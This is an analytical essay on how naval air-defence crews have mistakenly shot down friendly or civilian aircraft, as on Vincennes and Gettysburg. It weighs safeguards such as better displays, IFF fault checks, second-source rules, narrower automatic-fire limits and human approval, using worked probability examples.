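### Would better recognition have prevented past errors?

Several crews mistook one type of object for another, and a good classifier might have corrected them. An Airbus A300, the type Vincennes shot down, is nearly three times as long as an F-14, so a sufficiently fine radar range profile taken head-on could have distinguished the two. The profile would not have depended on the misread IFF reply, and an "airliner" label on the large screens would have contradicted the "F-14" tag.

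The case for machine learning is stronger with Gettysburg. Its crew lacked reliable IFF and data-link reports, but a radar classifier can work without them. Because the Houthis were attacking with missiles and drones, recognising the contacts as fighters would almost have been enough to identify them as friendly. Recognising a Reaper would similarly have helped the crew of Hessen identify the drone as friendly.

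An aircraft's type does not always reveal its allegiance, however. Both Iran and the United States flew F-14s in 1988, and both sides in the Falklands used helicopters, so HMS Cardiff's crew would still have had to find out whose helicopter it was. A crew can also disregard a correct label, as the Vincennes crew disregarded the correct altitude. And a classifier would add mistakes. If it labeled 1 percent of airliners as fighters, it would have mislabeled about 18 of the 1,775 airline flights that crossed the Omani control area in one week of July 1988.

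### Why an echo cannot reveal intent

A radar echo depends on an object's shape, materials and motion and on the viewing angle. A pilot's intentions affect the echo only when the pilot acts on them. If an attacker and an innocent pilot fly the same type of aircraft along the same path, their echoes are the same, and a classifier can't learn to distinguish them by radar, however much training data it has. The crew of USS Stark already knew that the approaching aircraft was an Iraqi Mirage, so even a perfect type classifier would not have given them new information.

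A contact's type and motion can still narrow down what it might intend. An anti-ship missile has only one purpose, so recognising one establishes intent. Software could also have alerted Stark's crew as soon as the Mirage turned towards the ship. The alert would have given them a reason to call the pilot and prepare their weapons, even without establishing his intent.

Bhutia and colleagues report 93 percent accuracy in predicting "intent". They label each aircraft hostile, non-hostile or suspicious based on its type and whether it is behaving as if to attack, which they define mainly as flying towards the observer and pointing at it. The 93 percent therefore measures how well the predictions match these rules, not what the pilots meant to do. They acknowledge that the method does not model deception.

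Under those rules, an airliner whose route passes over the ship is "suspicious" throughout its approach. If the classifier cannot distinguish the airliner from a bomber, the rules treat it as a medium threat, and a medium threat flying towards the observer can count as "hostile".

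## What lowers the risk of a mistaken shot, and what does it cost?

Better recognition of aircraft types would have helped several of the crews who fired by mistake, but it would not have shown them which friendly jets were still in the air or whether their IFF was working. Navies address those gaps with other safeguards, such as clearer displays, training and rules that require a second source. Some of these add almost no burden for a crew in combat, while others take seconds the crew may not have or let some real attackers through.

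Preventing a mistaken shot can also help the defence, because a ship that fires on a friendly jet has one fewer interceptor for the next missile. Friendly fire may be common in war. According to *Who Goes There*, an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, surveys from the Second World War and Vietnam suggest that it normally causes 15 to 20 percent of casualties, not the 2 percent of earlier estimates.

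### Showing a climb as a climb

The captain of Vincennes heard reports that a climbing airliner was descending, and the large screens in front of him did not show altitude. In his endorsement of the US Department of Defense inquiry, Admiral Crowe asked for a study of ways to mark a contact "ascending" or "descending" on those screens. He and the Secretary of Defense had visited a mock-up of the Aegis displays, and both thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between displays.

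Crowe also wanted procedure changed so that the captain's adviser or the anti-air warfare coordinator confirms important reports, especially any that change the picture just as the captain is about to fire. Reading a height from a console takes perhaps two seconds, and the crew had 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. This check catches errors people make when passing information along, but it does not catch a wrong sensor reading or help when a contact's true behaviour is ambiguous.

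### The TADMUS experiments

The US Navy responded to the Vincennes shooting with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's early tests, in which experienced officers used existing displays in simulated missions near a coast. The officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether a track was climbing or descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first threat assessment whatever they learned later. The two main explanations of the Vincennes crew's false report that the aircraft was descending rely on such errors, so neither requires an unusually poor crew.

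The researchers then built a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer. It left the decisions to them and rearranged data that the combat system already held. A later version, refined after the main experiment, had these features among others:

- An arrow beside each track's altitude showed whether it was rising, steady or falling.
- A side view plotted altitude against range, with the track's history and the reach of both sides' weapons.
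- A timeline listed the responses that the ship's orders called for and marked those the crew had already made.
- A panel set out the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions behind it.

The panel was meant to stop officers from overlooking evidence against their first guess. To call a track a threat, for example, an officer may have to assume that it carries a weapon. Seeing that assumption in writing might prompt the officer to send an aircraft to look.

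Eight expert teams tested an earlier version in a simulator. Each team worked through two scenarios with the prototype and two without it, in varied order, for a total of 32 runs. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous contacts and little time.

| Measure | Difference when teams had the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through a scenario | More |
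| Critical contacts identified late | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings and radar lock-ons | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer |

The drop in spoken exchanges is relevant to Vincennes, where the crew passed on the false altitude by voice. Officers who can read a number themselves depend less on a colleague who may have it wrong.

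Most of the other gains concern missed attacks. Morrison and colleagues did not report how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such shots, but that is only their opinion. The TADMUS experiment, with 16 runs using the display and 16 without it, was also far too small to measure a rare error. If teams without the display fired on the wrong aircraft once in every 100 runs, an experimenter would need about 4,700 runs in each condition to show reliably that the display had halved that rate.

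The researchers could not test the features separately either, so nobody can tell from these results whether an altitude arrow helps on its own. The designers dropped one unpopular feature of the tested version, a set of coloured squares that showed how well a track matched known threats. The display's main drawback was that it took officers' attention away from other displays. Observers found the officers looking at it in about two-thirds of their checks.

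### Training the team

General Crist, the regional commander in 1988, suggested that the Navy consider a programme to manage stress and measure its effects in battle simulations. TADMUS later developed training as well as displays. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in a 1999 progress report, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, put the full set of courses at about twelve and a half hours. They cut this to five and a half hours by concentrating on decision making and teamwork, and gave stress management a lower priority.

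In part of the training, crews rehearsed a difficult case and then replayed it. The rules in one set of scenarios required a crew to verify that an inbound aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. Near a coast, a hostile aircraft may be close enough to fire before it leaves that airspace. A team that has faced this problem in a simulator can agree in advance how to handle it. The training takes hours ashore but doesn't take up time during combat.

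Johnston and colleagues described the plan for the last TADMUS experiment before the results were in. It would compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. This comparison can show whether the combination works, but not how much of any improvement comes from the training. In another experiment with simulated combat, training changed teams' performance significantly, but the level of stress had no conclusive effect. The simulated stress may have been too mild, or the training may have helped for reasons unrelated to stress.

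Investigators of the Gettysburg shooting thought that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch team to understand what was happening, according to Task & Purpose. Stress training might address part of this problem. It would not replace the missed exercises with the carrier, because even a calm operator needs to know how the jets will return.

### Telling the crew what its equipment is missing

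Gettysburg's watch team did not know that its IFF was faulty, so it gave a missing reply too much weight. A ship could detect such a fault by regularly querying aircraft it already knows to be friendly. Suppose it queries five and warns the crew if it misses two or more replies. At the rates assumed earlier, working equipment misses one reply in fifty and faulty equipment misses half, so the test would catch the fault 81 percent of the time and raise a false warning 0.4 percent of the time. It would take seconds of radio time and need the crew's attention only when it raised a warning.

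A crew warned not to trust its IFF will be slower to fire on contacts that do not reply. Some of those contacts will be missiles, so the crew will miss some attacks. It is still right to be slower if the warning is true.

A display could also show how reliable each piece of evidence is. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, tested this with an aid that identified soldiers in simulated combat. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when its answer and its reliability appeared together than when they appeared separately. A warship's display might show "no reply" beside the number of known friends that had recently replied.

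Another approach is to show users why an aid might be wrong. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, users saw how old the data behind an aid's advice were and how many sensors had contributed. The aid was right in 70 percent of trials. It failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from one sensor, so a user who learned those two rules could always tell when to ignore it. A ship's equipment rarely fails so predictably. Displaying only the equipment's average reliability could mislead a crew, because equipment with an excellent average can still perform badly on a given night.

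The Navy has also spent more than $55 million trying to repair the equipment. In December 2025, unnamed senior officers told reporters about the repairs and 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. The repairs were not finished, and one official could not say "with full confidence" that everything was fixed, Breaking Defense reported. The officers gave no figures for how often IFF failed before or after the repairs, so outsiders cannot judge the effect.

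The official summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributes the shooting to poor integration, a lack of backup and weak cohesion, and does not mention IFF. Both IFF repairs and better communication are necessary. Repairs make a missing reply better evidence that an aircraft is not friendly, but repaired equipment will still sometimes fail, and the crew then depends on people telling each other about the failure.

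### Knowing which aircraft are due

A live message from civil controllers that Flight 655 had taken off would have given the crew of Vincennes far more information than the airline timetable did. Most airliners now broadcast their identity and position through a system called ADS-B. A ship can receive these broadcasts without transmitting anything, and a computer can compare them with radar tracks in a second or two.

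Suppose 98 percent of airliners broadcast a position that matches the radar track, and 5 percent of attackers successfully imitate one. A match then divides the odds of an attack by about 20. A contact that the crew thought 95 percent likely to be hostile becomes about 49 percent likely, far below the 91 percent threshold for firing on a possible airliner. The crew also becomes more likely to hold fire on the 5 percent of attackers whose disguise succeeds. A missing broadcast is weaker evidence, particularly where jamming of satellite navigation prevents airliners from reporting their positions correctly.

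Military aircraft often fly without the civil broadcasts that would identify them, so the position of a fighter returning to its carrier has to come from the data link or a shared plan. That plan must be updated when the mission changes, as it did on the night of the Gettysburg shooting.

Even recent position reports go out of date quickly. In an experiment with simulated infantry combat, a ten-second delay in the reported positions of friendly soldiers made a tracking aid much less useful, even when participants knew about the delay. An aircraft flying at 280 metres per second moves 2.8 kilometres in ten seconds, which may be enough for it to be mistaken for another contact.

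Shared plans also reveal where aircraft will be, so a government may refuse to tell allies about a secret drone flight, as may have happened with the Reaper that Hessen fired on. It could instead give allied ships an area where they must ask before firing, but that would hint at the flight and protect any hostile drone that entered.

### Requiring a second source

A navy can forbid its crews to fire until a second source confirms that a contact is hostile. The rule's effect depends on whether the two sources make mistakes independently. The earlier example had 1,000 contacts, 5 of them hostile, and a classifier that flagged 98 percent of attackers and 2 percent of the rest. Suppose a second source confirms 90 percent of the attackers that the classifier flags.

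| Rule | Attackers fired on | Harmless contacts fired on |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 4.9 | 19.9 |
| Two sources; the second repeats 1 mistake in 10 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Two sources; the second repeats 8 mistakes in 10 | 4.4 | 15.9 |

Both versions of the rule miss the same number of attackers, but the rule prevents far fewer mistaken shots if the sources share a cause of error. Crowe noted that four people on Vincennes believed the airliner was descending but may not have reached that belief independently. A useful rule would therefore have to specify that the second report come from a separate source, such as a controller in contact with the pilot, and not from another operator reading the same symbol.

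The rule also does more harm in a heavy attack. If 500 of the 1,000 contacts are hostile, it raises the number of attackers the crew fails to engage from 10 to 59. A commander could suspend the rule during such an attack but would have to restore it promptly afterward.

Even an independent source may not establish a contact's identity. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists four difficulties in combining evidence about identity. The evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different object, the sources may conflict, and the true identity may not be among the possibilities the system considers. A report is more likely to be attached to the wrong object when a track is broken or two contacts are close together. For example, a controller might correctly report that "the jet" has landed while the crew is looking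 at another jet a minute behind it.

### Narrower limits on automatic fire

Officers can restrict an automatic firing rule by height, speed, bearing or time. Some limits reduce protection only slightly. For example, a rule that applies only below 100 metres will never select an airliner at cruising height, but it still covers every sea-skimming missile. Another rule or the crew must handle missiles that dive from above.

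Limiting automatic fire by bearing involves a harder trade-off. In the earlier example, a ship beside a carrier had an automatic rule that would fire on a friendly aircraft every ten days. Suppose nine in ten of the friendly aircraft that match the rule return through a sector 20 degrees wide, and the ship requires an officer's approval to fire in that sector. The rule would then fire on a friendly aircraft once in 100 days.

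Attackers might come from anywhere within 180 degrees, so about 11 percent would come through the jets' sector. Against a missile that leaves 3 seconds to decide, the officer in the earlier example approves the shot in time twice in ten. The ship would fail to fire at about 9 percent of all attackers. That share would rise if the enemy learned which sector the jets used. The group could move the sector often, but each move adds another chance that a pilot or ship still has the old one.

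### Stopping a missile after launch

A crew that recognises its mistake after firing may still have time to save the aircraft. Captain Rogers turned the firing key 38 seconds before the first missile hit the airliner. The missile left the ship after 17 seconds and flew for the other 21.

Vincennes and Gettysburg fired Standard missiles, which in the last part of their flight home on the ship's radar beam as it reflects off the target. Cutting the beam should make them miss. In American usage, an order to "cease fire" stops further shots but lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also calls for destroying those missiles if possible. During the Gettysburg shooting, the strike group's staff was slow to give either order, and it is not publicly known whether anyone aboard the cruiser tried to stop the missiles.

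Aborting a shot after launch corrects a mistaken shot only if new evidence arrives within seconds. A crew that wrongly aborts a shot at a real missile may not have time to fire again. If officers come to see a launch as reversible, they may also fire sooner than the evidence justifies.

### Is human approval a safeguard?

Requiring a person to approve each shot helps only if that person prevents more harm than the delay and any wrong refusals cause. Someone who approves every shot only adds delay. Suppose a computer proposes 100 targets, 80 missiles and 20 friendly jets, and an officer blocks half of the shots at jets and one in twenty of the shots at missiles. That saves 10 jets and lets 4 missiles through. If each jet shot down counts as eight deaths and each missile that gets through as 30, approval prevents the equivalent of 80 deaths and allows 120. With 20 missiles and 80 jets, the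 same officer prevents 320 and allows 30.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, doubted that operators would help much without better preparation. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that automation had turned them into monitors, a job people do badly over long periods, and that routine drills did not give them the expertise to recognise when the system was wrong. The Tornado shooting fits his account, since the Patriot crew spent part of the minute it had repeating a test the computer had already done.

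In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre found more reason for confidence in Aegis. He described crews who understood their automation, chose its settings for the situation and practised constantly. On this view, officers exercise much of the human control through the rules they write and test before an attack. Gettysburg is a serious counterexample, but it does not refute him, because its crew had barely worked with the carrier and did not know the state of its own equipment. It shows that a navy can have the practices Scharre admired and fail to maintain them on a particular ship.

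In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems and their accidents, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued that decades of automation had reduced many operators to a minimal role, and that governments had come to accept this as human control. In their view, an operator needs to understand both the situation and how the system selects targets, and to have the time and ability to question the system's choice.

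One reply is that accidents are a poor sample, because the public seldom hears of an officer who refused a wrong shot, as Admiral Woodward did in 1982. Another is that the computer was right on Vincennes and people were wrong, so a larger human role would not necessarily have saved the airliner. Both replies have merit, but neither shows that human approval works when the officer has a few seconds and only the computer's label to go on. For that case, the conditions Bode and Watts propose are a better test than whether a person approves the shot.

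### One contact, 40 seconds left

Suppose a contact 19 kilometres from a cruiser is approaching low over the sea at 280 metres per second. Friendly jets are returning to a carrier nearby, and the contact has not replied to IFF. As before, the interceptor averages 800 metres per second and must hit the contact at least 5 kilometres from the cruiser. Launching takes 5 seconds. The crew has 40 seconds to order a single shot, but must fire within 18 seconds to leave time for a second shot if the first misses. The times in the table are assumptions.

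| Safeguard | Time needed | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the altitude and its trend | 2 seconds | Yes, though a missile and a low jet may look the same |
| Read a warning that IFF has failed | 2 seconds | Yes, if the ship has already tested it |
| Look for a matching civil broadcast | 2 seconds | Yes, but a returning fighter may send none |
| Ask the carrier's controllers on a direct voice line | 15 seconds | Yes, once |
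| Call the aircraft on two frequencies and wait for answers | 40 seconds | No |
| Search a printed flight schedule | 1 minute or more | No |
| Send an aircraft to look | Several minutes | No |
| Train the team or narrow an automatic rule | Hours or days | Only beforehand |
| Stop the interceptor in flight | 6 to 12 seconds available | Only if new evidence arrives at once |

The call to the carrier is worth making only if the crew has had the two-second warning about IFF. With the figures from the Gettysburg example, a crew that thinks its IFF works would fire even if the controllers claimed the contact as theirs. A crew that knows its IFF is faulty starts with a 40 percent chance that the contact is a missile. That chance falls to 4 percent if the controllers claim the contact and rises to 86 percent if they do not. The threshold for firing is 21 percent, so the controllers' answer decides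 whether the crew fires.

Suppose each interceptor stops a missile seven times in ten, and any shot at a jet destroys it. If the crew knows about the fault, firing at once results in the equivalent of 5.9 expected deaths. Reading the warning and asking the controllers takes 17 seconds, which leaves time for two shots and lowers the figure to 2.1. If the controllers take 25 seconds to answer instead of 15, the crew has time for only one shot and the figure is 4.5. Firing two interceptors together would bring it back to about 2.1, but the crew would use both even when one is enough.
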